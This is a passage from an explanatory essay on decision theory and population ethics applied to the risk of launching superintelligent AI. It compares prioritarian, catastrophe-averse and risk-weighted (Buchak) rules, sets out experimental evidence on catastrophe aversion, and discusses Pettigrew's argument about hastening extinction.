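Alternatively, the theory might rank two outcomes differently even though everyone is equally well off in both. Cibinel's example is a rule that ranks outcomes only by whether people wanted the policy that produced them. If everyone prefers the 90% gamble, society launches, and everyone dies, this rule ranks that outcome above one in which society refused and everyone lived another 40 years.

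The initial conflict with welfarism does not arise in the standard case, where everyone survives or everyone dies. People who value all years equally would accept a 90% risk, and people with γ = 0.5 would refuse it. Society can follow either group's unanimous preference and still rank 1,400 years for everyone above 40, and 40 above none. The conflict returns if the launch is certain to kill a random 90% of people. If society followed people's preferences, it would then rank that outcome above 40 years for everyone if they valued all years equally and below it if they had γ = 0.5, although the same numbers of people would live and die.

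### Verdicts on the 90% gamble

The table compares the positions on both versions of the gamble. Each version gives every person an expected 140 years. Those who give priority to the worse off use the square root.

| Position | 90% chance that everyone dies | A random 90% are certain to die |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, keeping all of Harsanyi's premises | Launch | Launch |
| Ex ante prioritarian, giving up expected utility for society | Launch | Launch |
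| Ex post prioritarian, giving up ex ante Pareto | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fleurbaey, giving up ex ante Pareto only where risk creates inequality | Launch | Refuse |

Some ex post prioritarians would accept the gamble. If people value each additional year equally, the 90% gamble becomes unacceptable only when the priority parameter η exceeds about 0.35. The square root corresponds to an η of 0.5, so it rejects the gamble.

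An ex post prioritarian can still argue for refusing the gamble when everyone faces the same fate. A planner who gives enough priority to the worse off, and decides as if fully informed, must refuse a version in which a random 90% of people die. That version gives each person the same chances of life and death as the one in which everyone shares the same fate. If only each person's own chances matter, the two versions are equally bad, and the planner should refuse both.

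Fleurbaey would reject the last step, because only one version leaves some people dead while others live for centuries. The step is also awkward for the ex post prioritarian, because it assumes that only people's own prospects matter, and the 90% gamble improves the prospects of everyone alive.

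## Is everyone dying together worse than the same number of separate deaths?

Bostrom treats the probability of doom as the expected fraction of humanity killed, so his test gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people. An online commenter on the paper called the certain deaths horrible but argued that the gamble on extinction was even worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. On this argument, anyone who gives even a little weight to future generations and rejects the certain deaths must also reject the gamble.

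The argument also applies to lower risks. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of what remains each year. Under Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time to launch is then after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32%. The reader compared this to killing 32% of humanity so that the rest could prosper.

Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the results were equally good. He added that a lottery over who dies gives everyone the same chance but produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would object to. He and the reader both see a difference between the two deals, but the reader's concern for future generations counts against extinction, while a concern for equality counts against the certain deaths.

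Jones raises the same issue at the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*. His planner treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people do not see the two risks as equivalent and suggests that this could lower the acceptable risk from AI, which follows only if those people think extinction is worse.

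We can compare the two risks using two versions of the standard case. In the all-or-none version, the launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years. In the fixed-fraction version, the launch is certain to kill a randomly chosen fraction *x* of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Separate risks in a large population amount to the fixed-fraction version. If 8.2 billion people each faced an independent 90% risk, the death toll would almost certainly be within 100,000 of 7.38 billion.

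*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. The fixed-fraction version has no spread and the all-or-none version has the most possible, so a catastrophe-averse planner must prefer the fixed-fraction version.

### Equal risks or fewer joint deaths

Wanting to avoid catastrophes can conflict with wanting to share risks fairly. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that if a planner judges safety policies by the number of people who die and prefers equal individual risks, they must also prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to having the expected number die for sure.

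Suppose a policy exposes one person to a 5% risk of death and another to a 15% risk, while a second policy exposes each of them to a 10% risk. The risks are independent, and the expected number of deaths is 0.2 under both policies.

| Result | Risks of 5% and 15% | Risks of 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 80.75% | 81% |
| One person dies | 18.5% | 18% |
| Both die | 0.75% | 1% |

Equalising the risks lowers the chance of exactly one death by half a percentage point and raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by a quarter of a point each. A planner who looks only at the death toll and still prefers equal risks must therefore think that an even chance of no deaths or two is better than one certain death. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the one certain death, and would do best to put the whole 20% risk on one person, because then the two could never both die.

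Keeney's result means that a planner who judged AI launches by the death toll and wanted equal risks would prefer the all-or-none version at every value of *x*. But the result assumes that individual risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) argue in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, in which risks are linked. For example, if two people each had a 10% risk of dying but could never die together, their risks would be equal with no chance of a double death.

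Everyone has the same chance of dying in both versions of the launch, which differ only in how the risks are linked. A planner can therefore want equal risks and still prefer the fixed-fraction version, as long as they consider people's individual chances as well as the number of deaths. Wanting equal outcomes is harder to reconcile with catastrophe aversion.

### Scoring outcomes by their equal equivalent

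Fleurbaey proposes a rule that cares about unequal outcomes without adding caution when everyone shares the same fate. It relies on the equally-distributed equivalent of an outcome, which is the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. With the square root as the measure of priority, the formula for *N* people is

*E* = [(√*v*₁ + √*v*₂ + … + √*v*_N) / *N*]².

If Carlie has 80 and Dave has 20, the equivalent is 45 each. The average is 50, so the inequality is as bad as losing five units per person. If both have 50, the equivalent is also 50, because squaring reverses the square root. Fleurbaey's rule, the expected equally-distributed equivalent, averages *E* across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

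Under Fleurbaey's rule, launching at *x* = 90% is better than not launching if there is a 90% chance that everyone dies, but worse if it is certain that 90% of people die. In the all-or-none version, there is a 10% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years and a 90% chance that everyone gets zero. The score is 0.1 × 1,400, or 140, compared with 40 for not launching. In the fixed-fraction version, exactly a tenth of people get 1,400 years and the rest get none. The average square root is 0.1 × 37.4, or 3.74, and squaring it gives a score of 14.

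He gets the same ordering for ordinary hazards. Suppose two people would each live another 40 years, and a hazard will on average kill one of them immediately. With the square root, the score (higher is better) is 10 if the hazard is certain to kill exactly one person, 15 if each faces a separate 50% risk, and 20 if it kills both or neither with equal probability. A planner using this rule would therefore give up the most to remove the hazard that is certain to kill one person, and the least to remove the one that kills both or neither.

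Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one with a good chance of killing nobody. He concedes that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills either everyone or no one over separate risks, but he blames this on what he calls the illusion of "catastrophe avoidance". He thinks people want to avoid shared disasters no matter what only because they fear that the death of one generation would endanger the next. If the planner has already included future people in the calculation, this fear is no reason to count the disaster again.

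Two travel examples from Rheinberger and Treich support his diagnosis. The US president and vice president fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that if a family of four had to fly, and one of the four available aircraft had an unknown defect, they should all fly together. Each person's risk would be the same either way, but flying together would almost eliminate the chance of bereavement. In both examples, joint deaths are better or worse than separate ones because of their effects on other people. Extinction would leave no one to grieve, so bereavement counts against the fixed-fraction version unless the survivors are whole groups of families and friends, as the reader of Bostrom's paper suggested they could be.

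Fleurbaey's rule is awkward too, because its verdict can depend on people the choice does not affect. If half of the people counted have 40 years whatever happens, and only the other half take the all-or-none gamble, the acceptable-risk threshold falls from 97.1% to 93.6%. If nine in ten are unaffected, it falls to 86.6%. The threshold falls because a catastrophe would leave those who took the gamble worse off than everyone else.

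In reality, the only people who face no risk are the dead. Fleurbaey acknowledges that it seems wrong for their well-being to influence decisions about future risks. Leaving them out would make the evaluation depend on when it is made, though he thinks this would rarely cause problems in practice. He also defends counting the well-being of the dead, since people may reasonably worry about future generations ending up worse off than their ancestors.

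### Four rules and two ways to die

A planner who is averse to catastrophe but not to inequality can do the reverse of Fleurbaey and apply a concave function to everyone's total years in each outcome. The table compares this rule with Fleurbaey's and the two kinds of prioritarianism, using the square root in each case. For simplicity, it uses the average instead of the total, which gives the same thresholds.

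| Rule | All-or-none version | Fixed-fraction version |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarian | √[(1 − *x*) × 1,400] > √40, so *x* < 97.1% | √[(1 − *x*) × 1,400] > √40, so *x* < 97.1% |
| Additive ex post prioritarian | (1 − *x*) × √1,400 > √40, so *x* < 83.1% | (1 − *x*) × √1,400 > √40, so *x* < 83.1% |
| Expected equally-distributed equivalent | (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97.1% | [(1 − *x*) × √1,400]² > 40, so *x* < 83.1% |
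| Concave function of the total | (1 − *x*) × √1,400 > √40, so *x* < 83.1% | √[(1 − *x*) × 1,400] > √40, so *x* < 97.1% |

Every condition in the table reduces to either 1 − *x* > 1/35, which means *x* < 97.1%, or 1 − *x* > 1/√35, which means *x* < 83.1%. The ex ante rule gives both versions the same threshold because each person's expected years are the same in both. The additive ex post rule averages square roots over both people and outcomes, so it gives the same result whether 1 − *x* is a share of the population or a probability.

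The other two rules treat the death of a fixed share of people differently from an equal probability that everyone dies. Fleurbaey's rule applies its curve only to differences between people, and in the all-or-none version everyone has the same fate. The rule based on the total applies its curve only to differences between outcomes, and the fixed-fraction version has only one outcome. Under that rule, the certain death of 90% of people would be acceptable, because the survivors' long lives raise the average to 140 years, but a 90% chance of extinction would not be.

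A planner who is averse to inequality can prefer a risk of everyone dying together to the certain death of the same expected number of people. Extinction leaves nobody worse off than anybody else, so a planner who objects only to inequality counts nothing against it except the years of life lost. A planner who is averse to catastrophe ranks the two outcomes the other way.

Neither rule matches the view of the reader who thought the certain deaths horrible and extinction worse. Another rule does. It takes the square root of each person's years, averages the results within each outcome, and takes the square root again before averaging over outcomes. This gives a threshold of 83.1% for the fixed-fraction version and 58.9% for the all-or-none version. The rule can reject both deals, but it requires more aversion to bad outcomes for society as a whole than to inequality within an outcome.

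Other functions can also make shared disasters worse. Rheinberger and Treich describe one by Bommier and Zuber, who multiply people's contributions instead of adding them:

*W* = [1 − (1 − ε*v*₁)(1 − ε*v*₂) … (1 − ε*v*_N)] / ε.

A positive ε makes the planner averse to catastrophe. If ε is 0.01 divided by the population size, and well-being is measured in remaining years, the threshold is about 67% for the all-or-none version and 97% for the fixed-fraction version.

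Rheinberger and Treich point out that rules sensitive to joint deaths generally let the well-being of unaffected people change the verdict, as Fleurbaey's rule does. Many scholars consider this a serious defect. The additive rules avoid it, but they rank the two versions equally.

### Four things a planner may care about

In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) explains such disagreements by separating four concerns a planner might have. His example is a raw food, such as milk or eggs, that might kill one in three people who eat it. There are three people and three equally likely outcomes. Staying healthy is worth 1 and death is worth 0. Regulation would make the food safe but costly or less enjoyable, giving everyone 2/3 for certain.

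Without regulation, the food might kill all three people in one outcome and nobody in the other two. It might kill a different person in each outcome. Or it might kill the same person in every outcome, for example because only the elderly are vulnerable. The average is 2/3 in every case, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The table applies the square root to one concern at a time and converts the result back to the original scale.

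| The planner's concern | All die or none do | A random person dies | A known person dies | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal expectations | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| The risk each person faces | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Unequal outcomes | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Catastrophe | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The columns for shared deaths and for a random death correspond to the two versions of the AI launch, with *x* at one-third. In these two columns, the concerns reproduce the pattern of thresholds in the previous table, in the same order. Concern about unequal expectations matches the ex ante prioritarian rule, concern about the risk each person faces matches the additive ex post prioritarian rule, concern about unequal outcomes matches Fleurbaey's rule, and concern about catastrophe matches the concave function of the total.

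A planner concerned only about individual risk would rather have one known person die than expose everyone to danger, because nobody then faces any uncertainty. Bovens says this may seem inhumane in the case of food, but he gives other cases where it makes sense. For example, an admissions test that reliably picks the best two of three applicants is better than one that picks at random, even though the weakest applicant then has no chance of getting in.

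Planners can combine these concerns and give them different strengths. Suppose a planner applies an Atkinson function with strength *a* to differences between people within each outcome, and another with strength *b* to differences between outcomes. If both strengths are below 1, the thresholds are

1 − (1/35)^(1−*a*) for the fixed-fraction version, and

1 − (1/35)^(1−*b*) for the all-or-none version.

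Aversion to inequality affects only the fixed-fraction version, and aversion to catastrophe affects only the all-or-none version. Additive ex post prioritarianism has both aversions, but it sets *a* and *b* equal, so the aversions cancel out and it is neutral between the two versions.

Bovens thinks the right balance depends on the kind of harm. When people could die, he finds it plausible to care most about avoiding a catastrophe. If the worst outcome were financial ruin from medical bills, inequality might matter more. His view about deaths would favour a high *b* for the AI gamble, but he offers it as a judgement about cases rather than an argument, and it doesn't answer Fleurbaey's objection that fear for later generations is no reason for extra caution once the planner has counted those generations.

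### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed experiments in which people chose between policies that would affect other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic option, 3 show catastrophe aversion, and 3 are mixed.

The best-known experiment closely resembles the two versions of the launch. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people would certainly die. The other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. 78% chose the gamble when the wording emphasised deaths, but 72% chose the certain option when it described the same results as lives saved. When Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option. These answers don't reveal a settled attitude towards catastrophe, since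 the wording reversed the majority.

Other studies described only losses. Fischhoff varied the number of deaths and their probability, and at least 70% chose the gamble every time. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the opposite. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to reduce large accidents.

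The evidence is contradictory on whether people prefer the certain death of one unidentified group member to a separate risk of death for each member. Hammerton and colleagues (1982) compared these options in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*. In a group of 100, the separate risks would be 1% each, leaving a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of the 118 participants approved of the certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse choice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks.

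Keller and Sarin also tested the conflict that Keeney had identified. They told participants that 100 islanders were susceptible to a fatal disease and that there was too little serum to give everyone a full dose. Sharing it equally would give each islander a 10% risk. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. All but one of the 53 participants chose to share it equally.

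Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal sharing spreads out the possible death tolls slightly more. But the difference is tiny. The expected toll is 10 under both plans, and its standard deviation is 3.00 with equal sharing and 2.96 without it. Participants' choices also almost perfectly matched their views about which plan was fairer. The result is strong evidence that people want to share risks equally, but very little evidence about whether they mind people dying together.

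Experiments with money give some evidence that people mind a loss less when others share it. In one, by Friedl and colleagues, participants were willing to pay more to insure against a loss that might strike them alone than against one that would strike everyone.

Catastrophe aversion also depends on the kind of hazard. Itaoka and colleagues found it in choices about nuclear power, while Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. Rheinberger's estimates imply that people treated an accident with 100 deaths as only about 48 times as bad as an accident with one. This may reflect what psychologists call numbing, a weaker emotional response to each additional death, more than a considered view that later deaths matter less. Some participants also said they would hold a planner responsible for many small accidents but regard a rare large one as bad luck.

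Officials may be more averse to catastrophes than the public. A study of 22 senior French administrators found strong catastrophe aversion, although their responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. About 40% of Swedish administrators preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40% preferred to prevent small ones, and the rest had no preference. Members of the Swedish public preferred to prevent the frequent small ones.

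The choices about lives were all hypothetical, and most scenarios put fewer than 1,000 people at risk. A disaster on that scale leaves society intact, so people's answers can't show how they would compare partial loss with extinction. The results that Rheinberger and Treich list as showing acceptance include a ranking exercise by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, with scenarios of up to 200 million deaths. But even that is only about two-thirds of the US population and a small fraction of humanity.

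Some European regulators have nevertheless built catastrophe aversion into safety rules. These rules limit how often accidents of each size may happen, and the limit falls faster than the death toll rises. Under one such rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich object that rules like this lack a sound theoretical basis.

Applied to AI, these limits would be far stricter than any rule in the table of thresholds. Suppose a regulator tolerated an accident with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years. Even if the permitted frequency fell only in proportion to the death toll, the regulator would allow an accident that killed 8.2 billion people at most once in 820 billion years. Most of this strictness comes from discarding options that exceed the limit before comparing costs and benefits. Regulators would therefore reject the launch whether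 success meant 60 more years of life or 1,400.

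## What does risk-weighted aggregation do with catastrophe and utopia?

Every welfare function compared so far weights a possible outcome in proportion to its probability. A 10% chance of disaster counts twice as much as a 5% chance of the same disaster, whatever else might happen. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, drops this assumption and lets a decision-maker give an outcome extra weight because it is among the worst an option could bring.

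In the standard case, risk weighting lowers the acceptable risk, as a curved function does. The two approaches differ sharply once an outcome worse than extinction is possible. The worst few per cent of possibilities can then determine the choice, and risk aversion can favour either launching AI or holding back.

### Starting from the worst outcome

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) introduces the theory with a choice between a risky start-up and a stable job. The stable job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's.

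We can reach the same figure by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The start-up is certain to bring at least 1. It has an 80% chance of bringing at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak replaces each probability *p* in this sum with *r*(*p*), where the risk function *r* goes from 0 to 1 and never falls as *p* rises. People who care more about the worse possibilities have a convex risk function, such as *p*², which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. The sum becomes

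1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10.

Someone with this risk function takes the stable job, although the outcomes are worth exactly as much to them as before. In general, let the outcomes have utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, from worst to best, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as outcome *i*. The score is

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

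With *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. The examples below use *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k*, where a higher *k* means more caution. Here *p* is the chance that the gamble goes at least as well as a given outcome, so if *k* is a whole number, *p*^*k* is the chance that *k* independent tries would all go at least that well. The score is therefore the expected utility of the worst result from *k* tries.

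### Two reasons for the same caution

In the standard case, the worst result of a launch is zero years, and the only improvement is 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x*. Launching is better if (1 − *x*)^*k* × 1,400 is more than 40, which gives a threshold of

*x* < 1 − (1/35)^(1/*k*).

| *k* | Acceptable-risk threshold | Curvature γ with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 90.7% | 0.33 |
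| 2 | 83.1% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 69.4% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 50.9% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 29.9% | 0.9 |

A curved utility function can exactly match the effect of risk weighting on this gamble, so we can't tell from the gamble which attitude a cautious person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares a great deal about being sure of some coffee. Expected utility theory has to give both the same curved utility function, while Buchak's theory gives the second person a straight utility function and a convex risk function.

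The two attitudes give different results when there is a third outcome. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a launch that doesn't kill everyone gives people a one in ten chance of 1,400 years of life and otherwise leaves them with their 40. Someone with γ = 0.5 would accept a 33% risk of catastrophe. Someone with *k* = 2 would accept only 14%, because the long life is now unlikely and squaring its probability leaves it with very little weight.

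The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that no curve can explain.

| Choice | Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| First | B | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Second | C | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | D | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most people choose A and D. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, choosing A means that 10% of the utility of $5 million is more than 11% of the utility of $1 million. Subtracting the shared 89% chance of $1 million from both options shows that choosing D means the opposite, so no utility function can satisfy both conditions.

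Risk weighting can fit these choices. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, with *k* = 2. A then beats B by 0.020 to 0.012, and D beats C by 1 to 0.990. Lowering the chance of winning from 11% to 10% reduces the weight on winning only slightly, while lowering it from 100% to 99% reduces that weight about ten times as much. Buchak considers these preferences rational. Some defenders of expected utility reply that the table omits the regret of a person who ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million. If we count regret as part of the outcome, ordinary expected utility can fit the choices too.

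### When extinction is not the worst outcome

A failed launch might leave people alive in terrible conditions, for example under a permanent totalitarian regime. Suppose that launching has an 80% chance of bringing utopia, in which everyone gets 1,400 good years, and a 15% chance of extinction. The remaining 5% is a chance of 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a year of utopia is good. The three outcomes are worth 1,400, 0 and −1,400, and not launching is still worth a certain 40. The launch scores

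−1,400 + *r*(0.95) × 1,400 + *r*(0.8) × 1,400.

| *k* | Weight on misery | Weight on extinction | Weight on utopia | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 1,050 |
| 2 | 9.75% | 26.25% | 64% | 760 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 44.6% | 32.8% | 142 |
| 6 | 26.5% | 47.3% | 26.2% | −4 |

A planner launches at *k* = 5 but refuses at *k* = 6, where misery gets slightly more weight than utopia even though utopia is 16 times as likely. In six attempts at this gamble, the chance that at least one ends in misery is about the same as the chance that all six end in utopia.

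If the 5% chance of misery were instead an extra 5% chance of extinction, the planner would launch up to *k* = 15 and refuse from *k* = 16. The total chance of failure is 20% either way, so the difference comes entirely from how bad the worst outcome is.

The worst outcomes dominate because of the shape of the risk function near its two ends. A small probability *q* of the worst outcome gets a weight of about *k* × *q*, while the same probability of the best outcome gets only *q*^*k*. A 1% chance of the worst outcome therefore gets 199 times the weight of a 1% chance of the best at *k* = 2, and about 30,000 times the weight at *k* = 3.

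Even mild risk aversion can therefore turn the decision against launching if the miserable outcome is bad enough. If that outcome were ten times worse, at −14,000, launching would still score 420 under the plain sum, but −469 at *k* = 2.

Unlike the Atkinson functions, risk weighting can handle outcomes worse than death, because it uses only the gaps between outcomes. Adding the same number of years to every outcome raises every score by that number, so counting whole lives gives the same ranking as counting remaining years.

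Risk weighting also affects which safety measures are most valuable. In the gamble above, shifting one percentage point of probability from misery to extinction is worth 14 years under the plain sum, as is shifting one point from extinction to utopia. At *k* = 6, the first shift is worth 67 years and the second is worth 28.

### When holding back has the worse tail

So far, not launching has guaranteed 40 good years. But if a country holds back, a less careful rival might build the same technology. Suppose that not launching therefore brings a 6% chance of the miserable outcome and 40 good years otherwise. Launching now scores higher at *k* = 1 and at every higher *k*, including those at which the planner would have refused before. Launching is the cautious choice here because its chance of misery is one percentage point lower, even though it still carries a 15% chance of extinction.

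Pettigrew (2024), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that this reasoning can favour hastening extinction. Longtermists think the long-run future should be one of our main priorities. Pettigrew grants what many of them assume, that the value of a future is the total happiness in it minus the total suffering, counting everyone who will ever live. These values alone do not tell us how to choose when we are uncertain, so he adds that we should choose in Buchak's way and that people should bring their own reasonable attitudes to risk to moral decisions. His last premise is factual, and he supports it with a model of four possible futures. The values below are in years of extremely happy human life.

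| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so preventing extinction looks excellent by expected value. At *k* = 1.5, however, misery gets almost five times as much weight as happiness. Preventing extinction raises the probabilities of the other three futures proportionally, and the added misery outweighs everything else. Someone with this risk function would therefore get a higher score by making extinction more likely. Yet their caution is not extreme by ordinary standards. They would choose a certain 36 years over an even chance of 100 years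 or nothing.

Pettigrew also gives a stronger version of the argument, which is meant to apply even to people who are not cautious. It relies on deferring to the risk attitudes of everyone affected. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) disputes that step. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises, and he does not commit either way.

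The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed probabilities and values. With the probabilities in the table, extinction scores higher than survival once *k* passes about 1.4. If the miserable future were a thousand times less likely, the mediocre future would be enough to outweigh it, and survival would score higher at any moderate *k*. Nobody has evidence that could fix such tiny probabilities to within a factor of a thousand. If art and science made the happy future three times as good without making the miserable one any worse, survival would score higher at *k* = 1.5, but not at 1.6.

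Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make two objections to hastening extinction that hold even for a very cautious person. First, people who fear a miserable future can work against its causes, such as totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from misery to a mediocre or happy future than to shift the same amount to extinction. Second, they think attempts to hasten extinction would probably make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to stop having children, so realistic attempts would involve something like war, environmental destruction or dangerous technology, and many of these would leave survivors in a worse world.

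One of their examples is faster progress towards AI that might kill everyone. They point out that such an AI might instead disempower humanity without killing it. Someone who accepted all of Pettigrew's premises would therefore still need to know how a failed launch would probably end. The premises could favour speed if failure usually meant extinction, but they would favour caution if it often meant lasting misery.

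### Does risk aversion strengthen longtermism?

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, take almost the opposite view from Pettigrew. They argue, first in terms of expected value, that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. They then say that risk aversion "seems to strengthen" their case, because the work they recommend reduces the risk of catastrophe and risk aversion generally makes that more valuable. They think much the same is true of ex post prioritarianism. In a footnote, they mention both curved utility and risk weighting and consider the difference unimportant for their purposes.

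Greaves and MacAskill's general remark about risk aversion is right if the catastrophe is the worst thing that could happen. But it doesn't cover cases like Pettigrew's model, where misery is worse than extinction, so preventing extinction also makes the worst outcome more likely.

Their argument about AI does, however. In the scenarios they consider, a civilisation lasts for a very long time whether or not AI goes well, and safety work affects how good that civilisation is. They note that this work would be worthwhile even if the survival of civilisation were bad in expectation. Pettigrew's argument gives no reason to oppose it, because it moves probability from very bad futures to better ones. Risk weighting makes this kind of safety work more valuable, but leaves the value of only preventing extinction in doubt.

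### Ranking people instead of outcomes

The same formula can rank people instead of outcomes. We start with the well-being of the worst-off person and add each improvement, weighted by *r* of the fraction of people who enjoy it. If Carlie's well-being is 80 and Dave's is 20, the score at *k* = 2 is 20 + 0.25 × 60, or 35, compared with an average of 50. When *k* = 2, the score equals average well-being times one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, which is 0.3 here.

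The philosopher Jacob Nebel calls this rule rank-weighted utilitarianism. Buchak has defended it by imagining someone who must choose for a society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Other people's lives are possible outcomes for that person, so caution about risk leads them to give more weight to the worse off. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the risk function as a solution to a problem of distributive justice among a person's possible future selves.

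Unlike prioritarians, rank-weighted utilitarians give a person's benefits extra weight only because others are doing better. In the all-or-none version of the AI gamble, everyone always does equally well, so ranking people while averaging over outcomes in the usual way leaves the threshold at 97.1%. If a fixed fraction of people is certain to die, the threshold at *k* = 2 is 83.1%. If we rank outcomes by their total well-being instead, the threshold at *k* = 2 is 83.1% in the all-or-none version and 97.1% in the fixed-fraction version. Rank weighting can therefore express either inequality aversion or catastrophe aversion, depending on what we rank.

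Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case in which cautious individuals and an impartial planner disagree. The version below uses the standard case's figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

| Policy | Person | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| First | Bob | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Ann | 1,400 | 0 | 40 |
| Second | Bob | 40 | 40 | 0 |

At *k* = 2, Ann prefers the first policy, which guarantees her 40 years, because the second scores 39.3. Bob also prefers the first, by 0.14 to 0.016, because he will probably get nothing under either policy and the first offers the larger possible gain. But in every column, the two policies give out the same two numbers of years and differ only in who gets which, so an impartial planner has no reason to prefer either policy.

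Nebel has shown that this kind of conflict can be worse. If the second policy also gave Ann and Bob three extra days in every column, it would be certain to produce a better distribution, yet both would still prefer the first policy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people's attitudes to risk probably don't show what is in their best interests. A planner who disagreed could require equal treatment of people's prospects rather than of their final outcomes.

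### Plans that the planner will want to abandon

Risk weighting also makes it hard to stick to a plan. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that superintelligence turns out to be feasible. If it is, launching carries a 75% risk of killing everyone and a 25% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Otherwise, everyone has 40 more years.

Suppose a planner with *k* = 2 must choose a policy before learning whether superintelligence is feasible. Never launching scores 40. Launching if possible has a 7.5% chance of killing everyone, a 90% chance of 40 years and a 2.5% chance of 1,400, which scores 35.1, so the planner decides never to launch. If superintelligence then turns out to be feasible, launching scores 0.25² × 1,400, or 87.5, and the planner now prefers to launch. Someone with a curvature of γ = 0.5 would favour launching both before and after learning that it is feasible.

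The planner's preferences violate the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same results when some event occurs, the principle requires us to choose between them based only on their results when it does not. Briggs's (2015) review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* explains three ways such a planner might behave. A naive planner does what looks best at each step, and could end up paying to reverse earlier decisions. A resolute planner makes a plan and keeps to it. A sophisticated planner predicts their own later choices and takes them into account.

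In this example, a sophisticated planner would support a binding ban on launching even if it shortened everyone's life by four years. The ban would guarantee 36 years, which is better than the 35.1 the planner expects without it. Yet rejecting the ban and then not launching would give everyone 40. Buchak replies that this better course isn't available, since the planner knows they would launch if they could. She rejects naive choice and thinks cautious people can be either sophisticated or resolute. Briggs counts the four wasted years against the theory. A resolute planner would avoid this loss, but a government can't easily be resolute on behalf of its successors.

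Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a stranger example, with two inhabited planets. There is a 30% chance that both will become dystopias, each worth −100, and a 70% chance that both will become utopias, each worth 100. An extinct planet is worth 0. At *k* = 2, a planet facing this gamble scores −2, so a cautious planner would rather have it extinct. The planner controls one planet and can end civilisation there now or wait. A planner who waits has a 50% chance of being able to reach the other planet and end civilisation there too.

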